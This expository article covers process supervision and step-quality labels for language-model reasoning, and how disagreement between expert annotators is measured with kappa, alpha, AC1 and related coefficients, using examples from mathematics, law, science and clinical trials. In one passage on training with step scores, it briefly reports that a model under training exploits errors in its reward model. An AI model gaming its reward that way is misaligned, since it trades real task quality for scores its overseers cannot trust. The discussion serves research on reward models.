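# Expert disagreement over the quality of reasoning steps in law, ethics, science and history

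## What is a step-quality label, and what is it used for?

Language models usually write out their reasoning step by step before answering a hard problem. A *step-quality label* is a judgment of whether, or how far, one of those steps is sound. *Process supervision* trains a model on these labels. *Outcome supervision*, which is cheaper, uses only judgments of the final answer.

Labelling steps can be worth the extra work because a right answer can rest on bad reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a school problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days. A model's solution reached the correct answer, 12, using the step "there are 2 days in a day". The paper compares a model trained to imitate human-written solutions with one trained on final answers alone. They got similar shares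 of final answers wrong, 22.3% and 23.5%, but their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with a correct answer, annotators found at least one bad step in 11.4% of the imitating model's and 19.8% of the other's. These are rough averages over raters. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both raters must see the error and rises to 31.7% if one is enough.

### From labels to a score

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI applied the method on a much larger scale and to harder mathematics. They trained a model to write solutions with each step on its own line. Data labellers who had passed a screening test then marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, and researchers still train models on it.

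Researchers have to choose where one step ends and the next begins. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProcessBench*, a test set of 3,400 solutions with expert labels. They found that line breaks split some solutions into fragments and left others as long paragraphs with several moves in each, so they had a language model divide all the solutions into steps again before the experts saw them.

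A *process reward model* is a model trained on step labels that scores new steps. It reads the problem and the solution so far, and after each step it puts out a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the step is sound. The usual training objective is binary cross-entropy, which Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, write in a form equivalent to this:

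$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t}\Big[\,y_{i,t}\log q_{i,t} + (1-y_{i,t})\log(1-q_{i,t})\Big]$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is the label on step $t$ of solution $i$ (1 for sound, 0 for unsound), $q_{i,t}$ is the model's probability that the label is 1, and $N$ is the number of labelled steps. Since $y_{i,t}$ is either 1 or 0, one of the two terms is zero for each step. If the label is 1 and the model's probability is 0.9, the loss for that step is $-\log 0.9$, about 0.11. If the label is 0, the loss at the same probability is $-\log 0.1$, about 2.3. Training lowers the total loss, so it moves the model's probabilities towards whatever labels the labellers gave.

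The loss takes one label $y$ for each step, which assumes that each step has one correct label. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) says openly that process supervision provides "the ground truth about each step". If two experts disagree about a step, somebody has to choose between their labels before training starts. Training on both labels doesn't help much, because the model then does best by predicting 0.5, which is also the sensible prediction for a step it knows nothing about. (Soft labels, training targets that give the share of labellers choosing each option, at least don't assume a single answer.) Most process reward models classify steps one at a time with a loss of this kind, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that this leaves them sensitive to noisy labels.

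### What the scores are for

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) test their model on finding the first wrong step, choosing among answers, and supplying the reward in reinforcement learning.

To choose among answers, one model writes many solutions to the same problem, the process reward model scores each step, and a rule combines the step scores into one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply them. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60 and twenty give 0.36, so multiplying lowers the scores of long solutions. Using the lowest step score instead worked about as well. By picking the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions per problem, they got 78.2% of 500 test problems right. A program graded the answers by comparing them with a key.

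Step scores can serve as a reward in training. Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 candidates for the next step, kept the highest-scoring one, continued from it to the end of the solution, and trained the model on the results. Step scores also help when outcome rewards don't distinguish between attempts. Gan and colleagues describe the common case in which every attempt at a hard problem ends in a wrong answer, so all attempts earn the same reward and some widely used training methods have nothing to learn from. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls process reward models a central component of both answer selection and this kind of credit assignment. Mistakes in the labels matter more in training than in ranking, because a model under training tends to find and exploit whatever the scorer wrongly rewards. Gadetsky and colleagues saw this happen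 quickly with a reward model trained on human labels.

Human labels are expensive, so much of the field has looked for a substitute. The usual method is to run a model forward from a given step several times and count how often it reaches the right final answer. (Papers on this method also use "soft label" to mean the share of successful runs, which involves no human labellers.) Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, object that this measures how likely the model is to succeed from a step, not whether the step is sound. In their comparison, a reward model trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K scored 56.5 on ProcessBench, on a scale that combines accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions. One trained on 860,000 samples labelled by counting successful runs scored 40.1. When the models only had to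 pick the best of eight answers, they hardly differed (64.9% and 65.9% correct), so a test based on final answers can miss most of what human step labels add.

The substitute needs an answer key, which questions in law and ethics mostly lack. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that automatic checking fails for tasks with several valid outcomes. Step labels in law and ethics therefore mostly have to come from human judgment or from a model that imitates it.

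### Marking only the first error

Most of these datasets record only where a solution first goes wrong. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked for the first step with a "major mistake", meaning one that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. They then labelled every earlier step correct and every later step incorrect. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first negative step, to save labour and to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple.

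Zheng and colleagues give a deeper reason, which is that a step can be correct in itself but build on an earlier error. Suppose one step works out that x = 2 when x is really 3, and the next step doubles it and gets 4. The doubling is correct, but the 4 is wrong because the value of x was wrong. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes the difficulty as a choice between judging a step by its local correctness and by its contribution to the final answer. It avoids the choice by discarding everything after the first error.

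That was less of a problem when models rarely recovered from a mistake. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested three existing process reward models on solutions that all ended in the right answer. The three correctly passed 98%, 93% and 79% of the solutions with no errors, but 88%, 59% and 27% of those containing a mistake that was later fixed. The paper's own rule counts a later step as incorrect if it builds on the error, and as correct if it repairs the error or starts a new, error-free approach. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) has a similar rule for reasoning about sound recordings, based on whether the later step uses the earlier mistake as a "load-bearing premise". Gan and colleagues' model estimates, for each step, the chance that it breaks a sound argument and the chance that it repairs a broken one.

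So the doubling step gets "incorrect" under Uesato's rule, no label under Lightman's, and "correct" from anyone told to judge it on its own, even though all these labellers agree about the mathematics.

### Presence, correctness and quality

Labelling instructions also tend to run together three questions that can have different answers:

- **Presence:** does the argument contain the step it needs?
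- **Correctness:** is the step, as written, true or valid?
- **Quality:** granted that the step is correct, how good is it? (Is it relevant, well supported, worth making?)

Lightman and colleagues mix correctness with quality in their labels. A negative step is "incorrect or unreasonable", and a positive step must be correct and also move the solution forward. They describe the neutral label in two ways. The body of the paper uses it for ambiguous steps, such as subtly misleading ones, while the appendix uses it for correct and reasonable steps that make no progress. A misleading step would probably be negative by the appendix's wording. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) separates the criteria more clearly, at least in its labelling prompt, which asks for separate scores for whether each step is valid on its own, consistent with what came before, and efficient as a way towards the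 solution.

Labeling whether a step is present raises a different problem, because a missing step has no line to put a label on. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error if the solution's validity depends on it. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had physicists mark the first false step in physics solutions, and did not count a plausible claim as false merely because its proof was missing. The same gap could therefore count as an error in one dataset but not in the other.

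### A scooter in the park

For an example outside mathematics, suppose a bylaw reads "No vehicles in the park", a stock case in legal philosophy since H. L. A. Hart used it in 1958. Someone asks a model whether the bylaw covers an electric scooter, and the model answers in four steps.

| Step | What the model writes | What a labeller could check | What calls for interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
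| 1. State the rule | The bylaw says "No vehicles in the park." | The wording of the bylaw | Almost nothing |
| 2. Classify the scooter | An electric scooter is a vehicle, since it has a motor and carries a person. | Whether it has a motor; whether the bylaw defines "vehicle" | What "vehicle" means here, if the bylaw has no definition |
| 3. Appeal to purpose | The rule exists to protect people on foot, and a fast scooter endangers them. | Whether a preamble states a purpose; how fast the scooter goes | Which purpose counts, if the record shows several or none |
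| 4. Conclude | So the rule covers the scooter. | Whether this follows from steps 2 and 3 | How much weight each carries, if only one of them holds |

A labeller can check step 1 like a line of algebra, by reading the bylaw. Step 2 can be checked that way only if the bylaw defines its terms. One lawyer reads "vehicle" as anything with a motor that carries people. Another thinks a park rule is meant for cars and motorbikes, and that a scooter is closer to a bicycle. Neither has misread anything, and no other document exists that both would accept as deciding the matter. A court could rule on it, and a labeller could then check step 2 against the ruling. The ruling would settle the law in that place, but it would not show that the losing lawyer had reasoned badly.

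The three questions come up again at step 3. One lawyer may think the text is decisive and see no need for the step. Another may think the rule was really about noise. A third may accept the purpose but think it has little support. If all three enter a 0, the data will show perfect agreement even though their reasons differ.

The first-error convention also fits this argument badly. A labeller who rejects step 2 stops there, so steps 3 and 4 get no label. In algebra this usually loses little information, because the later lines inherit the mistake. But in this argument, the purpose of the rule is the same whether or not a scooter counts as a vehicle, and some lawyers would argue for step 4 from purpose alone. The procedure doesn't record the labeller's opinion of step 3, so no one can compare it with that of a colleague who accepted step 2 and went on.

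An *interpretive domain* is a field in which competent practitioners justify conclusions by reading and weighing materials, with no agreed procedure for proving a step right. Law, ethics and history are the clear cases, but parts of science also qualify, as when researchers argue over what an ambiguous result supports. A single argument can contain both interpretive steps and steps that an agreed procedure can prove right, as step 1 shows.

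Training and testing normally require a *gold label*, the single label treated as correct for an item. It usually comes from a majority vote or from adjudication, in which another expert or a discussion settles the dispute. The mathematics projects filtered out disagreement to protect their gold labels. Lightman and colleagues admitted only labellers who matched the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on a screening test. Uesato and colleagues dropped annotators who agreed too little with the others. Zheng and colleagues discarded any solution on which no three of five experts gave the same answer. These filters are reasonable for arithmetic, where a person who keeps disagreeing is probably wrong. In the scooter example, they could remove a lawyer for holding a minority view of step 2, or remove the whole argument because experts disagree about that step, even though step 2 is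 a large part of the reason to ask a lawyer.

How much harm that does depends on three things that there was little reason to study in the mathematics projects. The first is how often lawyers, ethicists, historians and scientists disagree about steps like this one. The second is how much of that disagreement disappears once they have corrected their slips and worked from the same information and instructions. The third is what a model should learn from the disagreement that remains.

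## How is agreement between labellers measured?

The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of steps to which two experts give the same label. Every study should report it, but it can be high even if neither expert can recognise a bad step. If 95% of the steps are sound and both experts pass nearly every step, they will agree most of the time.

*Chance-corrected agreement* tries to take out the matches that would have happened anyway. The best-known coefficient is Cohen's kappa, for two labellers:

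$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is raw agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each labeller kept their own overall label frequencies but assigned labels without looking at the steps. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals $P_e$, and negative when it is lower than $P_e$. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that $P_e$, which is not observed directly, comes from a model of how people would label if they agreed only by chance, and that coefficients differ mainly in the model they use.

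### The same 92% with two different kappas

In an invented example, two readers label 100 steps as pass or fail and agree on 92. If each passes 95 steps, the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$, is 0.95 × 0.95 (both pass) plus 0.05 × 0.05 (both fail), or 0.905. Kappa is then 0.015 / 0.095, or about 0.16. If each instead passes 50 steps, $P_e$ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.84.

| | Each reader passes 95 | Each reader passes 50 |
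|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 91 | 46 |
| One passes, the other fails | 8 | 8 |
| Both fail | 1 | 46 |
| Raw agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Expected agreement | 0.905 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.16 | 0.84 |

The gap comes from how often the readers failed the same steps. In the lopsided set, each reader failed five steps, and they had only one in common. In the balanced set, each failed 50, and they had 46 in common. Raw agreement does not reflect this difference, which matters a lot if the labels are meant to teach a model what a bad step looks like.

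But a kappa of 0.16 is misleading on its own too, because it sounds like widespread disagreement when the readers gave the same label to 92 steps out of 100. It also doesn't show that they are bad at spotting unsound steps in general, since the set contained very few.

The same pattern appears in real data. In *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026), pairs of university instructors independently scored computer science students' research proposals on 36 criteria, and the students' reviews of each other's proposals on 24. They scored whole documents by criterion, not steps of reasoning. Raw agreement, with partial credit for near misses, averaged 0.79 for proposals and 0.89 for reviews, but chance-corrected agreement was higher for proposals (0.20) than for reviews (0.13). On several criteria more than 90% of the scores were identical, and Zyska and colleagues consider raw agreement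 more informative there. Skewed scores probably don't fully explain the low chance-corrected figures, since the seven criteria on research methodology had the lowest raw agreement of any group, 0.62, and a chance-corrected figure of only 0.18.

### Alpha and the intraclass correlation

The chance-corrected figures in that study are Krippendorff's alpha, which starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

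$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. In *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, James (2026) notes that alpha, unlike kappa, works with any number of labellers, allows for missing labels, and can treat a near miss on a scale as less serious than a wide one. Alpha also pools everyone's labels to work out $D_e$, whereas kappa keeps each person's frequencies separate. Two variants of kappa share some of alpha's advantages: Fleiss' kappa takes more than two labellers, and weighted kappa gives credit for near misses. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, think weighted coefficients like alpha suit many labelling tasks better, but warn that their values are even harder to interpret.

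For numerical scores, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation*, the proportion of variation in scores that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters or random error. It has several versions, which can give very different values for the same data. Suppose one reader scores four steps 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a stricter reader scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. They never give a step the same score, so raw agreement is zero. The intraclass correlation is 1.0 in the version for *consistency*, which leaves out the constant gap between the readers, and 0.77 in the version for *absolute agreement*, which includes it.

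Some versions give the reliability of several raters' average score instead of a single rater's score. If one rater's reliability is 0.50, the average of five such raters has a reliability of about 0.83. A study that reports only 0.83 hasn't shown that any one expert's label is reliable.

### Does AC1 repair kappa or hide the problem?

The low kappa in the lopsided set is an example of what statisticians call the kappa paradox. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a coefficient called AC1 as a more stable alternative. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. With two labels, that term is

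$$P_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the average share of passes. The reasoning, as Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, lay it out, is that labellers are certain about some items and flip a coin on others. When at least one of them is flipping a coin, they agree half the time. Nobody can see which items those are, so Gwet estimates their share as $4\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 1 when passes and fails are equally common and close to 0 when nearly everything passes. Half of that is the chance term. AC2 is the version for ordered scales, with partial credit for near misses.

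In the balanced set AC1 is 0.84, the same as kappa. In the lopsided set it is 0.91.

*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) reports Gwet's argument for AC1, which is that kappa assumes too much guessing because its chance term treats every label as if it were assigned at random. A reader who passes 95 steps may have recognised that all 95 are sound, and discounting the agreement would then seem unfair. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), which Gwet co-wrote, gives an example from the diagnosis of personality disorders in which the same ratings have a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. In simulations cited in *Multi-Label Agreement*, Konstantinidis and colleagues also found that AC1 often varies less from sample to sample than several forms of kappa.

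Vach and Gerke object that $2\pi(1-\pi)$ is the probability that two independent labellers with the same pass rate *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, and for a given raw agreement it rises as the labels become more lopsided. In their example, two raters each pass 90% of items but never fail the same one. They agree on 80% of items, which gives a kappa of −0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76. The invented readers had an AC1 of 0.91, but they could have expected about 0.90 if they had passed 95% of the steps at random without reading them.

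Hoek and Scholman, in *Evaluating discourse annotation*, view AC1 more favourably but found similar oddities. In two of their worked tables, two coders agree on 100 of 120 items. AC1 is 0.80 in the table where they never agree on the rare label, but only 0.67 in the one where the labels are balanced. Adding a third label that nobody uses raises that 0.67 to 0.78. This could easily happen with step labels, where the instructions may offer a "neutral" option that labellers ignore. Kappa also behaves oddly. When two coders gave opposite labels to 110 of 120 items, kappa was 0.004, about what chance would produce, while AC1 was −0.83.

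For step labels, the objections to AC1 look stronger than the case for it, because the hard part of the job is finding the unsound steps, and AC1 can be high even when readers agree on none of them. But a low kappa doesn't necessarily mean the readers are poor. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* also quotes Kraemer and colleagues' reply to Gwet that high reliability is very hard to achieve on any measure when the items are nearly all alike. On that view, the low kappa in the lopsided set accurately reflects how little evidence the set contains about the readers' ability to tell good steps from bad.

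A simpler remedy is to report agreement separately for each label. GATE's *Appendix F*, part of the documentation for a text-annotation tool, recommends doing this alongside kappa. Agreement on "fail" is twice the number of steps both readers failed, divided by the total number of fails they gave. In the lopsided set that is 2 / 10, or 0.20, against 0.96 for "pass". In the balanced set both are 0.92. These figures are not corrected for chance, but they show which label has low agreement.

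### Other ways a figure can mislead

Agreement coefficients such as kappa and alpha can't be used to distinguish a difference in strictness from a disagreement about which steps are wrong. Suppose a strict reader fails 30 of 100 steps and a lenient one fails only 10 of those 30. They agree on 80 steps, and they may well rank the steps identically but differ in how bad a step has to be before it fails. Two other readers who each fail 20 steps, with 10 in common, also agree on 80, but each fails ten steps that the other accepts. Kappa is 0.41 for the first pair and 0.38 for the second, and alpha is 0.38 for both. The table of counts can hint at the difference, because all 20 disagreements in the first pair are over steps that the strict reader fails and the lenient one passes.

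James notes that two annotators' scores can correlate perfectly even when one annotator always scores higher, so a high correlation doesn't show that they would pass the same steps.

**Different step boundaries.** All the coefficients so far assume that the labellers judged the same items, which may not be true if they divided the text into steps themselves. One reader of the scooter argument might treat the classification and the appeal to purpose as two steps, and another as one. A researcher who compares labels only where the boundaries match will probably leave out the passages that were hardest to divide and overstate the agreement.

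This problem is common in law, where lawyers in a study discussed later counted different numbers of arguments in the same texts. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) had two experts with PhDs in tax law extract the legal issues from Italian tax-court judgments, and measured how well they agreed on the issues as a separate result. Some measures handle boundaries and labels together. Gamma, which James describes, finds the best alignment between two people's units and then counts differences in both position and label. Agreement is easier to calculate when everyone is given steps that somebody else has already divided, but then the study can't show whether experts would have divided the argument in the same way.

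**Agreement after discussion.** If labellers talk until they settle every dispute, raw agreement is 100% regardless of where it started. That figure reflects the discussion, including who gave way to whom, so agreement is better measured beforehand. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which sorts social media comments about harms from AI, reports two annotators' agreement before they resolved their differences.

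Labellers sometimes discuss other items before labelling the ones used to measure agreement. Piccioli and colleagues' experts wrote their guidelines together using one set of judgments, then labelled a separate set of 20 without seeing each other's work. Their agreement on those 20 shows how far two people with shared guidelines agree, but two tax lawyers who had never met might agree less. Zyska and colleagues' instructors also calibrated together before grading, and some discussed difficult cases throughout the semester.

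Researchers can raise measured agreement by dropping items or annotators. Suppose labellers agree on 80 steps out of 100 and the researchers discard half of the disputed ones as too unclear to use. Agreement rises from 80% to 89% (80 out of 90), although nobody has changed their mind. The mathematics projects' filters can have the same effect, whether they remove solutions without a majority or annotators who often differ from the rest. These may be good ways to make a clean dataset, but the agreement in that dataset is partly a result of the filtering.

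**Labellers who edit a model's draft.** To save time, researchers sometimes have a model propose the labels and ask experts to correct them. Suppose the model marks 80 steps as pass and 20 as fail. Two experts each change four labels, two from pass to fail and two from fail to pass, but they never change the same label. They still agree on 92 steps, and kappa is 0.75, but most of this agreement comes from the model's draft. Studies that use this method should report how many labels each expert changed and how often they made the same change, and should have experts label some steps from scratch. Zyska and colleagues' second group of data records whether instructors graded with a language model's support, so researchers could test how much difference the support makes.

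When labels are lopsided, the precision of kappa depends less on the number of steps than on the number of bad ones. In the set where each reader fails five steps, they share one fail and kappa is 0.16. It would be 0.37 with two shared fails and −0.05 with none. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.5 for this set, but the formula is less reliable with so few fails. For the balanced set, the interval is about 0.73 to 0.95.

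Kappa can also fail on very small samples. If one labeller gives every item the same label, expected agreement equals raw agreement and kappa is exactly 0, unless the other labeller also uses only that label, which makes kappa zero divided by zero. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, correctly calls that result undefined. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports kappas of 0.000 because one labeller used a single label throughout. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, although raters agreed in 13 of 14 cases for one and all 14 for the other. The second 0.00 looks like a software default, because kappa under perfect agreement is either 1 or undefined.

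### Where do 0.667 and 0.80 come from?

Researchers often treat a coefficient above 0.80 as good and one between 0.667 and 0.80 as marginally acceptable. Hoek and Scholman describe 0.67 as the common cut-off in computational linguistics and cite Artstein and Poesio's recommendation of 0.8, but say such guidelines have no theoretical basis. Landis and Koch use a different scale, on which anything from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". They acknowledged that their boundaries were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

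The same cut-off is also harder to meet on some datasets than on others. If each reader passes 50 out of 100 steps, they reach a kappa of 0.80 by agreeing on 90. If each passes 95, they need to agree on slightly more than 98. Applying a cut-off meant for one coefficient to another is worse. Switching from kappa to AC1 is enough to move the personality-disorder ratings above from "moderate" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, and Vach and Gerke say that nobody should apply the scale to AC1.

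A cut-off can still be useful if it is based on how the labels will be used. Someone who needs a single dependable label per step needs more agreement than someone who will average five experts or study why they differ. But reaching 0.80 doesn't show that the labels are right, because, as James points out, oversimplified or biased guidelines can also produce high agreement. If lawyers were instructed to fail any legal argument that appeals to purpose, they could agree almost perfectly, but their labels would be a poor measure of the quality of legal reasoning.

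### What a study needs to report

Two kappas from different studies are comparable only if the labellers did roughly the same thing under roughly the same conditions. To let a reader check, a study needs to give:

- **The labellers:** how many there were, their training and profession, and whether anyone screened or removed them for disagreeing.
- **The task:** whether they judged steps, passages or whole answers, who drew the boundaries, and the exact question and label options. "Is this step valid?" and "Is this step persuasive?" are different tasks even if both have a yes/no answer.
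- **The timing:** whether the figure comes from independent labels before any discussion of those items, whether it includes items later dropped, and whether labellers started from a blank page or a draft.
- **The counts:** the full table of who gave which label, raw agreement, and agreement on each label separately.
- **The coefficient:** its exact name and version, including any weights for near misses and, for an intraclass correlation, whether it describes one rater or an average.
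- **The uncertainty:** the number of items, the number with the rarer label, and a confidence interval. Steps from the same argument aren't independent of one another, so the interval should treat whole arguments as the sampling unit.

The best option is to release every labeller's individual labels. Anyone can then calculate whichever coefficient they prefer and examine the disagreements directly. Artstein, in a later chapter on agreement, warns that one overall coefficient can hide differences between annotators, between items and between labels. A kappa of 0.5 might mean mild disagreement everywhere, or near-perfect agreement on most arguments and a complete split on a few. A researcher who wanted to know whether law has contested steps would need to distinguish between these two cases.

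## How far do annotators agree on steps in mathematics and science?

Mathematics is a useful comparison because when two people disagree about a step in a proof, at least one is usually wrong and somebody can show it. Even so, well-qualified people working alone often disagree about where a solution goes wrong.

### Mathematics

The clearest figures come from ProcessBench, a test set that Zheng and colleagues built in 2024. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an exam. Three of them looked for the first wrong step in each solution. If they didn't all agree, a fourth and, if necessary, a fifth joined until three gave the same answer. The table shows how often the first three were unanimous, with solutions grouped by the annotators' final verdict.

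| Source of the problems | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad) | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Agreement falls as the problems get harder, probably in part because the solutions get longer. Flawed solutions to the olympiad problems average almost nine steps and those to the school problems about five, so annotators have more places to put the first error. Annotators also said they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves. Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions, and agreement would probably have been lower without these.

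Part of the gap between the columns comes from the task itself. Annotators who agree that a solution has no error necessarily give the same answer, but those who agree that it has an error can still pick different steps.

These percentages exclude the roughly 30% of solutions that the researchers discarded, nearly always because no three of five annotators agreed. The first three annotators were unanimous on about 66% of the solutions that were kept, flawed and flawless together. With the discarded solutions included, the share drops to roughly 46%.

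But three people are less likely to agree than two. Judging by how many annotators each solution needed, two of the original three would agree on 74% to 78% of the flawed school solutions in the final set, and on 56% to 65% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones. These figures are for raw agreement before any discussion, and the annotators had a reference solution to consult.

Slips probably explain much of this disagreement, but maybe not all of it. The annotators had to decide whether a missing justification undermined a solution, and mathematicians can reasonably differ about how much a solution may leave out.

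### Science problems with an answer key

*LSR-BEN* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to science and logic. Its dataset has 3,595 model-written solutions, about 400 in each of nine areas: physics, chemistry, biology, computer science and five kinds of logical reasoning. The science annotators had bachelor's degrees in the relevant subject. A commercial annotation company recruited the others, who also had bachelor's degrees. Three annotators checked each solution for its first wrong step, named the type of error and wrote down its cause. They could skip a solution if they didn't know enough to judge it.

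When the three annotators disagreed, each saw the others' labels and reasons, and either accepted another label or wrote a rebuttal. If they still disagreed, they read one another's rebuttals and decided whether to change their labels. The researchers then discarded any solution on which all three still differed, along with any that had a wrong final answer but no error the annotators could find. They discarded about 15% of solutions in total.

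Among the solutions that survived, all three annotators agreed on 87.2% in physics, 82.4% in chemistry, 81.0% in computer science and 76.2% in biology. In logic the figure ranged from 72.0% to 92.1%. (The paper also gives an overall figure of 76.4%, but this doesn't match its own rows, which average about 81%.)

The 76.2% agreement for biology isn't directly comparable with the 66.7% for flawed school mathematics, because the mathematics figure is from before anyone conferred, while the biology annotators had two chances to change their minds. The biology figure also includes flawless solutions, which are easier to agree on. The final labels don't show how many annotators changed their minds because they noticed a mistake and how many simply gave way.

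Both datasets stop at the first error. In *ProJudge*, by contrast, Ai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had six annotators with at least undergraduate-level expertise label every step of model-written solutions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The 50,118 step labels could show whether people who disagree about one step still agree about the next. The researchers had annotators label some solutions twice to measure agreement, and sent solutions with large discrepancies back for relabelling, but their account of these checks gives no agreement figure.

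### Judgments that depend on reading

All these problems had known answers. Two 2026 studies collected judgments that rely more on interpretation, but neither had anyone label reasoning steps.

Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026), in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, tested a literature-search product made by their employer, Redpine. They used a language model to check answers to biomedical questions against a list of claims that a good answer to each question should contain. To test the model's reliability, they had three PhD-level experts do the same checks on a sample, apparently without conferring. The experts judged whether each answer stated a claim, contradicted it or didn't address it, not whether the claim was true or well argued.

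Across 154 claims, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.53 for whether an answer stated the claim, even though that sounds like a simple reading task. Alpha was 0.75 for questions about sepsis, 0.52 for cardiology, 0.23 for neuroimmunology and 0.20 for immunology, though the immunology figure rests on just 16 claims. All three experts labelled every question in this part of the sample, so some were probably working outside their speciality. Dorm and Vesterbacka had decided in advance to require an alpha of at least 0.80, and to their credit they declined to call the model's grading adequate when the experts fell short, even though the product was their employer's.

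Such disagreements can arise over one of the listed claims, that stroke risk rises in a graded way as heart patients become more frail. If an answer says only that frail patients have more strokes than others, two experts who both understand it might still judge it differently. One might accept it as close enough, while the other might object that it leaves out the gradation.

Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, found even lower agreement. Mao assessed the quality of AI-generated research questions in astronomy by checking whether later papers had taken them up. Two labellers independently read 90 questions alongside the abstracts of later papers. They marked each question as answered, partially addressed, posed but still open, or not addressed, and separately recorded what had happened to its premise. Kappa was 0.17 on both tasks, with raw agreement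 of 41% to 44%. One labeller was a non-expert and the other was a commissioned team of professional annotators, so this is weak evidence about how far two astronomers would agree.

Mao attributes the disagreement more to the labels than to the people applying them. The instructions count a question as answered when later evidence "substantially answers" it, and people interpret that threshold differently. The non-expert marked only 9 questions as not addressed, far fewer than the team did. A test on a language model supports the same explanation. When Mao replaced the names of the labels with neutral codes but kept the definitions word for word, the model's new labels matched its old ones with a kappa of only 0.57, so it had been relying partly on the names. Two newer models agreed with each other at 0.60 but with the professional team at only 0.21, so checking the labels by comparing models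 would have made them seem far more reliable than they were.

### Judging clinical trials question by question

Risk-of-bias assessments are probably the closest thing in science to step-quality labels from working professionals. Researchers who review all the trials of a treatment have to decide how far to trust each one, and many use a tool from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes such reviews. In the current version, RoB 2, the reviewer answers a series of *signalling questions* about a trial with yes, probably yes, probably no, no or no information. An algorithm uses the answers to propose a rating for each of five areas, such as missing outcome data, and those ratings lead to an overall verdict of low risk, some concerns or high risk. The rules are explicit enough that *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) uses them to check whether a model's ratings follow from its answers.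 Reviewers make a chain of small expert judgments that leads to a conclusion, although they are answering fixed questions about a trial rather than labelling steps in somebody's argument.

Reviewers using the original Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials agreed only moderately, according to *RoB 2*, the paper that introduced the revised version. The revision doesn't seem to have improved agreement much. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four raters independently apply the revised tool to a random sample of trials. Agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.16 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.24).

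Some pairs of reviewers agree far more closely. In *The effectiveness of preoperative rehabilitation programmes on postoperative outcomes*, a review of exercise programmes before knee surgery, two reviewers working independently with RoB 2 agreed on 83% of the ratings by area (kappa 0.73). In *Effectiveness of Adult Health Promotion Interventions Delivered Through Professional Sport*, two reviewers of health programmes run through sports clubs reached a kappa of 0.91. Reviewers on the same team often rate similar trials and have probably discussed what to look for.

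Agreement within a team doesn't mean another team would reach the same ratings. *Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools* compares the final ratings that different review teams gave the same non-randomised studies, using a related tool. Each team had settled its own differences, but agreement between teams was limited, and very low on missing data and outcome measurement. *Disagreements in risk of bias assessment for randomized controlled trials* also found large disagreements between Cochrane reviews of blood-pressure treatments when they rated the same trials. The same caution applies to Sun and colleagues' figures. Three annotators who have read each other's rebuttals may agree on 76% of biology solutions, but three others might settle on different steps.

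In *ROBoto2* (2025), two reviewers independently rated 20 trials and then met to compare their ratings. One had tended to choose "some concerns" or "high risk" where the other chose "low risk". This is a *severity difference*, meaning that one labeller is consistently stricter than another. They had also disagreed over "yes" and "probably yes", which RoB 2's algorithms treat the same way. After the meeting, they agreed on every question.

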